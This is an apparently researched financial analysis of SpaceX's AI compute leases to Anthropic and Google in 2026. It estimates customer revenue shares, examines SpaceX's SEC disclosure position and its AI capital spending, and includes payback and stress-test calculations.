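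The committed parts, however, add up to about the right amount. On the June terms, Anthropic owed $5 billion for July through October, and Google owed $5.5 billion for October through March. Reflection could first exit at the end of December, which adds $0.9 billion for six months at $150 million a month. That makes $11.4 billion at full fees and leaves $2.7 billion for the ramps. Full fees for the ramp months would have been about $6.2 billion, so the customers would have paid a little under half the normal rate, which is plausible while chips are still arriving.

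The $14.1 billion is probably the total from the start of each agreement to its earliest exit. SiliconANGLE reported that the agreements had produced $1.6 billion of revenue by the end of June. If the $14.1 billion includes that sum, about $1.1 billion remains for Google's ramp from July through September. If it doesn't, Google would have to pay nearly the full fee in those three months, but the fee for that period was described as reduced.

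The same calculation helps to choose between versions of the clause. If Anthropic could have given notice from the day it signed, the three leases would have totaled less than $14 billion, even with no discount during the ramps. Under Musk's version, 180 days followed by another 90, they would have totaled more than $15 billion before any ramp payments. If notice could have run during the non-cancelable period, the total would have been less than $11 billion. Only the version in the June prospectus, three months followed by 90 days, gives a range that includes $14.1 billion.

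This evidence is good but not conclusive. "Contracted sales" is a press release's term and may not match the accounting measure exactly. SpaceX also had a compute agreement with Cursor, whose value could change the sum.

The same method gives a rough equivalent for the third quarter, counting from October 1 and using the terms that Anthropic published later that month. Google owed $5.5 billion up to its earliest exit. Anthropic owed between $12.4 billion and $21.7 billion from December, plus ramp payments for October and November. If each ramp payment was between the third-quarter average and the full fee, the two customers owed roughly $21 billion to $33 billion in total. Some of Anthropic's amendments may date from October, in which case a figure for September 30 would be lower.

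## How much of SpaceX's revenue comes from the two customers

Anthropic supplied about a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic and Google together probably accounted for about 42%, with Google still paying a reduced fee. Their combined share should exceed half once both pay in full, unless SpaceX's other revenue grows quickly or it signs another large customer.

### Customer B in the quarterly reports

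US accounting rules require a listed company to disclose every customer that provides 10% or more of its revenue. The company must give the amount but can leave out the name, and it counts all federal agencies as one customer.

Cape Fear Advisors found in the filings that Customer B, SpaceX's largest customer, provided 19.5% of revenue in the second quarter and 34.5% in the third. The table shows those shares beside the segment figures that SpaceX published in August and Gerut reported in October. Customer B's dollar amounts are its share multiplied by total revenue.

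| Revenue | 2025, full year | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | $4.1 billion (22%) | $0.62 billion (13%) | $0.96 billion (12%) | $1.77 billion (12%) |
| Connectivity | $11.4 billion (61%) | $3.26 billion (69%) | $4.29 billion (55%) | $5.25 billion (36%) |
| AI | $3.2 billion (17%) | $0.82 billion (17%) | $2.56 billion (33%) | $7.56 billion (52%) |
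| Customer B, within AI | None | About zero | $1.52 billion (19.5%) | $5.03 billion (34.5%) |
| Total | $18.7 billion | $4.69 billion | $7.81 billion | $14.58 billion |

SpaceX's quarterly revenue tripled between the first quarter and the third, and Customer B accounted for half of the $9.9 billion increase. Without Customer B, revenue would still have doubled, to about $9.5 billion. Customer B also provided two-thirds of the AI segment's revenue in the third quarter.

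### Why Customer B is almost certainly Anthropic

The Next Web wrote in August that the 19.5% figure pointed to Anthropic. Bloomberg identified Anthropic on October 29, citing only one person familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because the information was private, according to 杨 in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3*. Anthropic declined to comment and SpaceX did not respond, Stanciuc reported.

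SpaceX's figures support the claim, which otherwise rests on one anonymous source. Customer B provided 24.2% of revenue over the first nine months of 2026, or $6.55 billion. Its payments in the second and third quarters add up to the same amount. Allowing for rounding, it paid at most about $27 million in the first quarter, so it must have started buying on a large scale after March, which is consistent with Anthropic signing in May.

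The size of the payments rules out the other known customers. Google's lease began on June 5, and even a full month at its full fee would have been $0.92 billion, well below Customer B's $1.52 billion for the second quarter. Reflection AI did not start paying its $150 million a month until July. Cursor signed a compute agreement in April, but a start-up of its size is very unlikely to pay $5 billion a quarter.

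Customer B is probably Anthropic, though it could in theory be a company that nobody has disclosed. SpaceX put the extra revenue from its new cloud agreements at $1.6 billion in the second quarter, and Customer B's $1.52 billion would be nearly all of it. If Customer B were another company, Anthropic would have paid at most about $0.1 billion for two months' use of more than 220,000 GPUs.

The $1.52 billion also fits Anthropic's discount. It is 61% of the $2.5 billion that two months would have cost at the June fee, a plausible share for the two reduced-fee months. Customer B's third-quarter payments also nearly match Anthropic's short-term compute spending, which is further evidence that Customer B is Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors called the link between the two companies' filings "sound and short of certain," but the second-quarter figures bring it close to certain.

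### How much Google added

杨 reported that only two customers each provided more than 10% of revenue in the third quarter. One was Customer B. The other provided 16.6% and was probably several government agencies counted together. Google therefore provided less than 10%, or less than $1.46 billion, so Google and Anthropic together provided at most 44.5% of SpaceX's revenue. This limit would hold even if Bloomberg misidentified Customer B, because Google and Anthropic could not both have exceeded 10%.

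The limit depends on the 16.6% customer being the US government. If it were Google, the two AI companies would have provided 51.1% of revenue. But the same customer provided about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, before Google had a lease, and *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (Phillips, 2026) gives the government's share for that year as 20.9%. The customer's 16.6% comes to $2.42 billion, or $807 million a month, and its closeness to the fee of about $800 million that the New York Times reported for Google is a coincidence.

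SpaceX's second-quarter results allow a closer estimate of Google's payments. The $14.1 billion of contracted sales leaves about $1.1 billion for Google's reduced fees from July through September. This estimate treats the $1.6 billion already recorded by the end of June as part of the $14.1 billion, in line with SpaceX's definition of contracted sales.

The AI segment's third-quarter revenue leads to about the same estimate. Subtracting Customer B's share leaves $2.53 billion. Reflection owed $0.45 billion of that, and the segment's other products, mainly Grok and X, brought in about $0.96 billion in the second quarter. If they brought in the same amount in the third, about $1.1 billion remains for Google and Cursor together. Google's share would be smaller if Grok's revenue grew or Cursor contributed any.

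At $1.1 billion, Google provided 7.5% of SpaceX's revenue and paid about 40% of its full fee. With Anthropic's 34.5%, that makes 42%.

### The claim that rentals to the two rivals bring in more than half

The claim spread after a New York Times report of November 23 about Musk's frustration with SpaceX's progress in AI. According to a detailed Chinese summary, IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), the Times made the more careful statement that SpaceX's AI division now contributes more than half of the company's revenue. That matches the third-quarter figure of 52%.

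Later reports made the claim about the division's two best-known customers instead of the whole division. On November 24, Faisal (2026) wrote in *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* that renting computing power to Anthropic and Google brought in over half of SpaceX's revenue. Udinmwen made the same claim two days later.

The substitution adds about 10 percentage points. Reflection's lease accounts for three of them, and Grok, X and Cursor account for most of the rest. Reuters had described the segment more accurately in October, in a story KSL ran as *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. Reuters reported that SpaceX makes its AI money mainly by renting out capacity, and named Reflection alongside the two larger customers.

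Some reports also mixed figures from different periods. Kitson wrote that Anthropic spends around $3.1 billion a month, but Anthropic will not owe that much until SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, a condition that Faisal included. Three months at that rate would come to $9.3 billion, or 64% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, nearly twice Customer B's actual share.

The claim may still have been true when it appeared. In the third quarter, SpaceX earned about $2.8 billion a month from its other customers. Google's fee rose to $920 million a month in October, so the two would account for half of revenue once Anthropic paid about $1.9 billion a month. Anthropic paid an average of $1.68 billion a month in the third quarter. If its payments rose steadily from there to $3.1 billion in December, they would have been about $2.7 billion in November.

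Even if SpaceX's other revenue had risen by $0.3 billion a month since the summer, Anthropic would have needed to pay only $2.2 billion for the two customers to reach half of the total, still below the November estimate. Anthropic and Google probably provided more than half of SpaceX's revenue that month, but the reports gave no evidence for it, and the latest published quarterly accounts contradict them.

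### A quarter at full delivery

The first full quarter after SpaceX's expected final delivery to Anthropic will be January through March 2027. Anthropic would then pay $9.3 billion and Google $2.76 billion, a total of $12.06 billion. If the rest of SpaceX's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of $9.55 billion, total revenue would be $21.6 billion. Anthropic would provide 43% of that and Google 13%, for a combined 56%.

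This calculation counts some of Google's payments twice, because the $9.55 billion includes its reduced fees from the summer. Removing those fees, an estimated $1.1 billion, raises the two customers' share to 59%. The table shows how other changes would affect the simple calculation.

| Assumption for the quarter | Paid by Anthropic and Google | SpaceX's total revenue | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
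| Full fees, other revenue unchanged | $12.06 billion | $21.6 billion | 56% |
| Google's estimated summer payments removed | $12.06 billion | $20.5 billion | 59% |
| Google pays $800 million a month | $11.7 billion | $21.2 billion | 55% |
| Other revenue grows by 15% | $12.06 billion | $23.0 billion | 52% |
| Anthropic stays at its third-quarter average | $7.8 billion | $17.3 billion | 45% |
| The unnamed December lease belongs to a separate customer | $12.06 billion | $24.9 billion | 48% |
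| The unnamed December lease belongs to Google | $15.4 billion | $24.9 billion | 62% |

The disputed size of Google's fee hardly changes the two customers' share of SpaceX's revenue. The share depends most on who the unnamed buyer of the $1.11 billion-a-month lease is. If it is Anthropic, its $3.1 billion presumably includes the lease already, and the share stays at 56%. If it is a new customer, the share falls to about half (48%, or 51% after removing Google's summer payments).

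Starlink growth would reduce the share more slowly. Other revenue would have to rise by 26%, or $2.5 billion a quarter, to equal the two customers' full fees. The Connectivity segment added about $1 billion in each of the last two reported quarters. At that pace, and with no other growth, the two customers would still provide more than half of revenue until around the second quarter of 2027. Either could have given notice by then.

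SpaceX's own revenue target gives a similar share. In August, Johnsen, the finance chief, set a target of a $100 billion annual run rate by December, meaning a year at December's pace would bring in that much. According to The Next Web, Musk interrupted to say that SpaceX would get there "if we basically did nothing." Anthropic and Google's full fees come to $48.2 billion a year, or 48% of the target.

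Without the unnamed lease, the projection comes to $86 billion a year. Adding the lease as new business brings it to $99.7 billion, almost exactly the target. This match is weak evidence that the lease is separate from Anthropic's $3.1 billion, because SpaceX set the target in August and signed the lease in September. The company may have expected the remaining revenue to come from Cursor, Starlink or further orders from Anthropic. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter lists the anticipated run rate among the projections that the company warns it may not achieve.

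A new lease customer might not make SpaceX less dependent on the AI industry, since Anthropic, Google and Reflection all develop AI models. Analyst Craig Moffett has argued that the data center expansion needs customers outside technology. SpaceX did not disclose its revenue from such customers in its filing, according to EconoTimes.

### Compared with the US government and Starlink

Before the leases, investors who worried about SpaceX depending on one customer had the US government in mind. It provided 20.9% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. In May, Phillips treated that share as a sign of fragility, because the government could terminate its contracts at will or change its spending priorities. Anthropic's share of third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times as large.

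The government's share of revenue has fallen because SpaceX's other revenue grew faster. The government spent $2.42 billion in the third quarter, or 16.6% of revenue, which was about two and a half times its quarterly average in 2025. Its spending may rise further, since SpaceX won over $6 billion of multi-year contracts in the second quarter for Starshield, its secure satellite network for government. Musk expects NASA, once one of SpaceX's most important partners, to provide less than 5% of revenue in 2026, according to 杨.

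If SpaceX delivers all the computing power and government spending stays the same, Anthropic would pay SpaceX almost four times as much as the government. The government's payments come from several agencies that buy launches, crewed flights and satellite services from separate budgets, so a cut to one program would usually leave the others in place. Anthropic's payments depend on one company's need for chips and on two agreements whose first notice dates are about two months apart.

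SpaceX's Connectivity segment, which is mostly Starlink, fell from 69% of revenue in the first quarter to 36% in the third, even though its sales rose from $3.26 billion to $5.25 billion. ABC News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% as AI business grows* (2026) put the segment's year-over-year growth at 69%. If SpaceX were delivering all the contracted computing power, the segment's third-quarter sales would be 24% of total revenue.

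Anthropic paid SpaceX nearly as much in the third quarter as all Connectivity customers combined, including households, airlines, phone companies and governments. Starlink had 12.0 million subscribers at the end of June and added 1.6 million consumers over the next three months, so no single household's cancellation matters. The average subscriber paid $66 a month in the second quarter. At that price, SpaceX would need about 47 million more subscribers to replace Anthropic's full monthly fee.

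## Why SpaceX told regulators it does not depend on the Anthropic contract

On June 1, 2026, eleven days before its shares began trading, SpaceX told the SEC that its business did not substantially depend on its agreements with Anthropic. A company must publish any contract on which its business substantially depends. SpaceX has not published the Anthropic agreements, although they now probably supply about a third of its revenue.

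### The rule on publishing contracts

A company that registers shares in the United States has to attach certain documents, called exhibits, for investors to read. The Code of Federal Regulations lists them in *§ 229.601 (Item 601) Exhibits* (2023), part of the SEC disclosure rules known as Regulation S-K. Paragraph (b)(10) covers material contracts, meaning those important enough to affect an investor's decision.

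A company must file any material contract made outside the ordinary course of business. It usually doesn't have to file contracts that normally go with its line of work. But Securities Lawyer 101's *Form 10-K Exhibits* explains that some material ones must still be filed, including those with directors or officers and those on which the company is "substantially dependent". The same applies to contracts for large purchases or sales of property and equipment, and to important leases under which the company rents property from someone else. SpaceX owns the chips and rents them out, so the lease exception doesn't apply to its compute leases.

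The rule sets no percentage for substantial dependence. Its main example is a continuing contract to sell the major part of a company's products or services.

A company that files a contract may black out terms that are immaterial and whose publication would probably harm it competitively, according to Arnold & Porter (2019). Since 2019 it has not needed to submit a detailed application to the SEC to do so. Even a redacted version of the Anthropic agreements would probably have shown the exact notice dates and the delivery schedule, which outsiders have had to estimate.

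### The SEC's question and SpaceX's reply

SEC staff review a company's prospectus before it can sell shares, and send written comments that the company must answer. Their first letter to SpaceX, on April 24, contained 56 comments. Usvyatsky and McKenna (2026), in *Post-mortem*, compared this with a sample of 50 recent listings, which received an average of 22 initial comments and at most 45. The review went through four rounds.

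In a May 29 letter, which Cape Fear Advisors quoted, the staff noted that SpaceX had revised its prospectus after an earlier comment and now disclosed the Anthropic contract's fee of $1.25 billion a month. They asked "what consideration you gave to filing this agreement" and cited Item 601(b)(10). The wording suggests that SpaceX published the fee at least partly because the staff had pressed it for more detail.

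SpaceX's lawyers replied on June 1, the next business day, that SpaceX had made the agreements in the ordinary course of business and that none of the exceptions applied. Cape Fear Advisors quoted the lawyers' two reasons for denying substantial dependence.

SpaceX first argued that if the agreements ended, the computing capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because advanced AI computing was scarce, or SpaceX could use it for its own models. It also argued that either side could leave on 90 days' notice without contractual penalty. SpaceX called this right "inconsistent with the substantial dependence requirement" and said it had negotiated for the clause partly for this flexibility.

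SpaceX also filed its first amended prospectus that day. The amended version no longer described the rented capacity as "unused" and, according to Stocktwits, introduced the three-month initial period before either side could give notice.

### The case for SpaceX's position

SpaceX had a large business before Anthropic became a customer. Its revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion, and the Anthropic contract would add $15 billion a year. If SpaceX's other revenue had stayed at its 2025 level, Anthropic would have supplied about 45% of the new total of $33.7 billion. That is a very large share, but it is less than the "major part" in the rule's example. Cape Fear Advisors argued that SpaceX clearly depended on the contract, but it compared the $15 billion with 2025 revenue, which did not include the Anthropic fees.

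Anthropic's share of SpaceX's revenue has stayed below half since then. It was 34.5% in the third quarter, assuming Anthropic is Customer B. At full delivery it would be about 49% if SpaceX's other revenue did not grow, or 43% once Google also paid its full fee. The rule also applies to each contract separately. Anthropic now has two main agreements, and if each accounted for half of the full fee, each would supply at most about 25% of revenue.

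SpaceX's Nvidia chips would also still be useful without Anthropic, because they can run almost any developer's models. Musk considers SpaceX safer than other companies that rent out AI chips because it also has Starlink and its launch business, Stanciuc reported.

There is also some evidence that SpaceX wanted the short exit for its own reasons. Musk wrote on May 28, a day before SEC staff asked about filing the agreements, that SpaceX had requested it. A seller that badly needed one customer's money would normally try to lock that customer in for as long as possible. But SpaceX was already answering SEC comments about the deal when Musk posted, so the review may have influenced what he wrote.

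The claim that these were ordinary-course contracts may be the weakest part of SpaceX's legal case. SpaceX had owned an AI business for only four months and had made its first known agreement to supply computing power to outside AI developers in April. Anthropic's fee for one full quarter, $3.75 billion, was more than four times the AI segment's total revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026 (SpaceX, *S-1/A*, 2026). If the agreements were outside the ordinary course, SpaceX had to file them whether or not it depended on them. The ordinary-course claim became easier to defend later in the year, after SpaceX signed similar leases with Google and Reflection.

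### Why a short exit does not rule out dependence

SpaceX's second reason is true in a narrow sense. Because either side can end the contract on short notice, it secures little future income, and a careful company would not plan as if the money were guaranteed until 2029. The rule also concerns dependence on contracts rather than customers, so SpaceX could say it had never relied on the contract to keep Anthropic paying.

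A business can depend on income that could end at short notice. Someone whose whole salary comes from one employer depends on that job, even if either side can end it with a month's notice, and the short notice makes their position more precarious. If SpaceX's reasoning held in every case, a company could earn 90% of its revenue from one customer and still not substantially depend on the contract, as long as either side could leave with 90 days' notice.

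Investors usually treat a right to cancel as a risk, as Phillips did with SpaceX's government contracts. It would be odd to find the same right reassuring in the Anthropic contract.

The mutual exit clause lets SpaceX take its chips back by giving notice, but it would not replace the lost fees if Anthropic left first.

SpaceX's argument therefore depends mostly on its first reason. If SpaceX could quickly rent the chips to someone else at the same price, losing Anthropic would cost it little, however short the notice. If it could not, each month without a tenant would cost it $3.1 billion in lost fees, and replacing Anthropic at a 20% lower rent would cost it about $620 million a month. SpaceX pointed to the shortage of computing power in June, but the shortage would help it find a new tenant only if it lasted until Anthropic gave up the chips.

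Using the chips for Grok would keep them running but would not replace the rent. It would make money only if better models brought in more customers. SpaceX had also described the same capacity as "unused" less than two weeks before its reply.

The companies' later amendments also weakened SpaceX's argument about the exit clause. They guaranteed SpaceX more income from Anthropic, but barred both sides until 2027 from using the clause, which SpaceX had cited to the SEC as evidence that it did not depend on the contract. The argument will apply again once the non-cancelable periods end, though to a much larger share of revenue than in June.

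### Legal and economic dependence

SpaceX may therefore have been entitled to keep the agreements private while depending on them economically. Whether a particular contract meets the test for filing is a separate question from how much SpaceX depends on it. The degree of dependence is determined by how much revenue and growth SpaceX would lose if Anthropic left, and how long it would take to replace that revenue and growth.

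SpaceX's legal position is defensible, mainly because most of its revenue comes from elsewhere. The 90-day clause adds little support. However, "substantially" is a vague standard, and the rule gives "a major part" as an example, not a minimum. A regulator could reasonably decide that a contract supplying a third of revenue meets the standard, especially if the seller had no replacement ready.

The economic evidence points more clearly toward dependence. Anthropic's payments probably accounted for half of SpaceX's revenue growth between the first and third quarters. After the second-quarter results, S&P Global (2026) reported that SpaceX's management expected AI cloud services to remain the largest contributor to near-term growth. SpaceX could survive as a rocket and satellite company without Anthropic, but it would be smaller and grow more slowly than the company its management was describing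 to investors.

### What each company has disclosed since

SpaceX has not named Anthropic in its filings since June. In October it reported no material change to its general warning about 90-day exits, although Customer B's share of revenue had risen sharply since the August report. According to Cape Fear Advisors, it also reported that one customer owed 27.7% of all unpaid customer bills.

Anthropic disclosed the amended terms four days after SpaceX's October report because it was preparing to sell its own shares and had to describe its spending commitments.

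| | SpaceX's quarterly reports | Anthropic's prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Other party | Unnamed, probably "Customer B" | SpaceX.AI LLC, SpaceX's AI subsidiary |
| Monthly fee | Not given | About $3.1 billion at full delivery |
| Maximum total | Not given | $120.5 billion |
| First notice | After "a number of months" | After periods ending in January and March 2027 |
| Third-quarter amount | 34.5% of revenue, or about $5.03 billion | $5.0 billion of short-term compute, supplier unnamed |

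SpaceX's shareholders therefore had to read Anthropic's prospectus to learn how much their company's largest known lease had grown and when it could end. Timing probably explains this difference in disclosure more than openness does, because each company gave its fullest account of the deal while it was trying to sell shares. Even Anthropic did not name the supplier of its short-term compute.

By contrast, SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026) reported its $60 billion purchase of Cursor as a material agreement on June 16 and included a contract as an exhibit. This difference does not show that SpaceX broke the rule, because an acquisition of that size is plainly outside the ordinary course of business. But the ordinary-course label let SpaceX keep the text of the Anthropic agreements private, even though they could bring in up to twice the price of Cursor.

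The label could matter again in 2027. In July, Cape Fear Advisors expected SpaceX to report any material amendment or termination promptly on Form 8-K, but SpaceX then amended the Anthropic agreements without filing one. If it took the same view of a termination notice, shareholders might first hear about it from Anthropic, the press or SpaceX's next periodic report. SpaceX would still have to discuss important known trends in that report, and it could announce the news sooner.

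### Complaints and later SEC action

The SEC allowed the share sale to go ahead ten days after SpaceX's reply, without requiring the company to file the agreements. That decision was not a ruling that SpaceX was right. The SEC did not make the letters public until July 13, a month after trading began.

The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* had already pointed out that Musk's description of the deal as a 180-day lease raised a disclosure question for the listing, because it implied a much smaller commitment than a three-year contract. Renée Jones, a former head of the SEC division that reviews prospectuses, told The Information that companies are usually very cautious at this stage because strict rules govern what they tell the public.

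The formal complaints were about other matters. On June 10, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SEC to delay the listing over SpaceX's valuation and governance, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Calls on SEC to Delay SpaceX IPO* (2026). On June 16, SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds and owned no SpaceX shares, complained that the prospectus left out the departure of most of xAI's co-founders. It also questioned whether SpaceX should have tested xAI's assets for a loss of value, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

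As of early December, there was no publicly known SEC action or lawsuit over SpaceX's decision not to file the Anthropic agreements. SpaceX will have to apply the test again for its first annual report as a listed company, due in early 2027. By then, Anthropic should be paying close to the full fee, and the first non-cancelable period will be ending or already over.

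## What SpaceX has spent against revenue that can be cancelled

SpaceX pays for chips and data centers before it earns anything from them and expects to use them for years, but its largest customers have committed to only a few months of payments. In the first nine months of 2026, the company spent $40.0 billion on equipment and buildings for its AI segment. As of early December, Anthropic and Google were committed to paying $16 billion to $25 billion. Some of the equipment runs Grok and was never meant to be rented out, but SpaceX is still spending far more than the income it has secured.

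### Spending on AI in 2026

Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets. A company deducts this cost from its profit over the years it expects to use the asset, and each year's deduction is called depreciation. SpaceX also publishes adjusted EBITDA, its profit before depreciation, interest, tax, share-based pay and a few other items. This is roughly what a business earns from its operations before paying for equipment.

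The first-half figures come from SpaceX's second-quarter release, and the third-quarter figures come from 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026) and EconoTimes.

| | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, whole company | $10.11 billion | $18.37 billion | $19.59 billion |
| Capital expenditure, AI segment | $7.72 billion | $15.83 billion | $16.44 billion |
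| AI segment revenue | $0.82 billion | $2.56 billion | $7.56 billion |
| AI segment operating result | Loss of $2.47 billion | Loss of $1.26 billion | Profit of $0.43 billion |
| AI segment adjusted EBITDA | Loss of $0.61 billion | $1.15 billion | $4.95 billion |

SpaceX spent $20.7 billion in 2025, including $12.7 billion on AI, according to *The Eye-Watering Sum SpaceX Spent Last Year Reveals What’s Really Coming Next* (Phillips, 2026). In each of the last two reported quarters, it spent more on AI than in all of 2025.

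SpaceX's shares fell 6% to 8% in after-hours trading on the day of the results. Analysts had expected capital expenditure of $13.2 billion in the second quarter. Melissa Otto, who heads Visible Alpha research at S&P Global, told Fortune (2026) that the stock was down because AI spending was more than double what was expected. Analysts still raised their earnings forecasts sharply, along with their spending forecasts, according to *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026).

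In August, Bret Johnsen, the finance chief, told analysts to expect about the same level of spending in each of the next two quarters, according to a call transcript from SpaceX (2026). Third-quarter spending was about what he predicted, but in October the company forecast $35 billion to $40 billion for the fourth quarter, about twice as much. That would bring the total for 2026 to between $83 billion and $88 billion.

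SpaceX plans to build even faster in 2027. Musk said in October that he was fairly confident of adding 10 gigawatts of computing capacity that year, on top of the 2.5 to 3 gigawatts he expected by the end of 2026. SpaceX has not said what this will cost, but its 2026 spending allows a rough estimate. If AI's share of spending is the same in the fourth quarter as in the third (84%), SpaceX will have spent $69 billion to $74 billion on AI in 2026 while adding 1.7 to 2.2 gigawatts. That is $32 billion to $43 billion per gigawatt, so 10 gigawatts would cost more than $300 billion.

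The estimate is crude because some of this year's spending is on equipment that will start running in 2027, and next year's chips will be a newer generation with different prices. Still, it is well above what analysts expected before the October results. Gerut cited forecasts for capital expenditure of about $70 billion in 2026 and $197.4 billion in 2028.

It is unclear how much of the 2027 plan SpaceX is already bound to pay for. Musk said in August that SpaceX would build exclusively with Nvidia's chips and had an "understanding" that it would receive a very significant share of Nvidia's GPUs next year. An understanding may be easier to scale back than a firm order. If a large tenant left in the spring, SpaceX might be able to cancel or delay some purchases, but it could not recover the $40 billion it had already spent.

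### Where the money came from

SpaceX's operations brought in $3.5 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, enough to cover 12% of its capital expenditure. Investors and lenders supplied the rest. *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises* compared the company to a young startup because it burned $16 billion in the second quarter, twice its revenue.

Most of it came from the $85.7 billion share sale in June. Later that month SpaceX also sold $25 billion of notes (tradable debt) due between 2031 and 2056. Interest on them averages 5.855%, or about $1.46 billion a year. SpaceX used part of the proceeds to repay a $20 billion bridge loan (temporary borrowing until longer-term money arrives), so the notes added less than $25 billion to its funds.

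At the end of September, SpaceX had $51.3 billion in cash, $38.6 billion in securities it could sell quickly, and $38.0 billion of debt, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $19.593 Billion in Third-Quarter Capital Spending* (2026). The cash and securities totaled $89.9 billion, about $10 billion less than in June. At the spending rate forecast for the fourth quarter, and with no income, that would last a little over two quarters. SpaceX said its existing funds and other financing would meet its needs for at least the next 12 months.

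About a third of the debt, $12.9 billion, comes from three deals linked to the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. In these deals, called sale-leasebacks, SpaceX sold AI equipment to an investor and rented it back. The deals did not meet the accounting test for a sale, so SpaceX records them as borrowing.

SpaceX may add to this. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg and Semafor reported in October that Goldman Sachs was arranging a further $40 billion to buy Nvidia chips, with investors led by Apollo Global Management. A separate company, known as a special-purpose vehicle, would borrow the money, so the debt would not appear on SpaceX's balance sheet. SpaceX had not announced the plan, and the investors were still negotiating the price.

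The vehicle would need regular income to repay its lenders, presumably rent from SpaceX for the chips. If SpaceX signed a multi-year lease while its own customers could leave on 90 days' notice, it would bear about the same risk as if it had borrowed the $40 billion itself, but the risk would be harder to see in its accounts.

### How long a GPU takes to pay for itself

Johnsen defended the spending in August. He said SpaceX was getting its money back on new computing equipment in less than a year, so the spending was almost like an ordinary cost of sales. By comparison, he said, SpaceX's launch sites would benefit the company for a couple of decades.

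Johnsen's example was $6.7 billion of new cloud contracts from July, which cover six months and start to ramp up in October. They average about $1.1 billion a month. SpaceX's usual terms also secure six months of income, so the contracts may run longer. But if the equipment takes more than six months to pay for itself, the secured income in this example would run out first.

A simple calculation can test his claim. The number of months to recover a GPU's cost equals its installed cost divided by the monthly fee less running costs. SpaceX publishes none of these figures per chip, so each needs an estimate:

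- **Installed cost: $49,000 to $56,000.** Musk said in October that SpaceX would add about 200,000 Nvidia GB300 chips a month for the rest of the year, or 600,000 in the quarter. AI's likely share of the quarter's capital expenditure is $29 billion to $34 billion. The estimate assumes that all of this pays for chips installed in the same quarter, along with their buildings, power and cooling.
- **Monthly fee: $8,364.** This is Google's full fee per GPU, and it assumes that Google rents chips of about the same generation.
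- **Monthly running costs: $2,007, or 24% of the fee.** Between the second and third quarters, AI revenue rose by $5.0 billion and the segment's costs, before depreciation and share-based pay, rose by $1.2 billion, or 24% of that. Some of the increase came from Cursor and Grok, so this is probably too high for a lease.

On these assumptions, a GPU earns $6,357 a month after running costs and pays for itself in 8 to 9 months. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

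| Assumption | Earned per month after running costs | Months to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Google's full fee | $6,357 | 8 to 9 |
| Google pays $800 million a month in total | $5,266 | 9 to 11 |
| Installed cost is 50% higher | $6,357 | 12 to 13 |
| New chips rent at Anthropic's June rate | $1,839 | 27 to 30 |

The last row shows the risk from falling rents. It does not describe Anthropic's actual lease, which includes older chips that cost SpaceX less. Because running costs stay the same when rent falls, a 54% cut more than triples the payback period.

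The number of chips is another uncertainty, because Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module that contains two GPUs. If Musk was counting modules, each GPU would cost half as much and payback would take half as long.

Counting power instead of chips avoids that problem. Musk guessed in August that SpaceX could earn $30 to $50 per watt, presumably per year, from Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Subtracting the same 24% for running costs leaves $23 to $38. SpaceX is spending about $32 to $43 per watt this year, so the payback period would be 10 to 23 months. Johnsen's claim is plausible for new chips at mid-2026 rents, but near the favorable end of the range.

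SpaceX's secured income covers much but not all of this period. Google owes the full fee for six months, from October through March, after a ramp-up in which it probably paid about $10,000 per GPU. If the chips Google rents cost the same as the fourth quarter's, SpaceX would have recovered 82% to 93% of their cost by April 1, the earliest date Google's exit could take effect.

The newest chips rented to Anthropic are more exposed to cancellation because they arrive later. A GPU delivered on December 1 would have four to seven months of secured income, depending on which of Anthropic's two agreements covers it. If Anthropic paid the same fee as Google, SpaceX would have recovered between 45% and 91% of the GPU's cost by the earliest exit. Anthropic's fee for these chips is unknown.

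Cloud companies commonly depreciate their servers over five or six years. With a five-year life, a chip that earned back its cost in nine months would have more than four years left to earn a profit. If its customer left after six months, it would need only a few more months of similar rent to break even. The mismatch is therefore less severe than a comparison of total spending with committed revenue suggests, as long as rents stay high. The notes, however, fall due after 11.7 years on average, by which time SpaceX will probably have replaced today's chips at least once.

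### The third quarter without Customer B

A stress test shows how much of SpaceX's profit depends on Anthropic. It removes the $5.03 billion from Customer B, almost certainly Anthropic, from the results for the third quarter, when the AI segment made its first operating profit since the leases began. Depreciation stays the same because SpaceX would still own the chips. The middle column also keeps all running costs the same, while the last column assumes that SpaceX saves $1.2 billion, or 24% of the lost fees, by switching equipment off.

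| Third quarter of 2026 | As reported | Without Customer B, no costs saved | Without Customer B, $1.2 billion saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI segment revenue | $7.56 billion | $2.53 billion | $2.53 billion |
| AI segment operating result | Profit of $0.43 billion | Loss of $4.60 billion | Loss of $3.39 billion |
| AI segment adjusted EBITDA | $4.95 billion | Loss of $0.08 billion | $1.13 billion |
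| Company operating result | Profit of $2.79 billion | Loss of $2.24 billion | Loss of $1.03 billion |
| Company adjusted EBITDA | $8.81 billion | $3.78 billion | $4.99 billion |

Either way, both the AI segment and the whole company would have made an operating loss. SpaceX's net profit was $4.40 billion, which was larger than its operating profit because of items outside its operations. Without Customer B's revenue, and with no costs saved, SpaceX would have made a net loss of about $0.6 billion before any change in tax.

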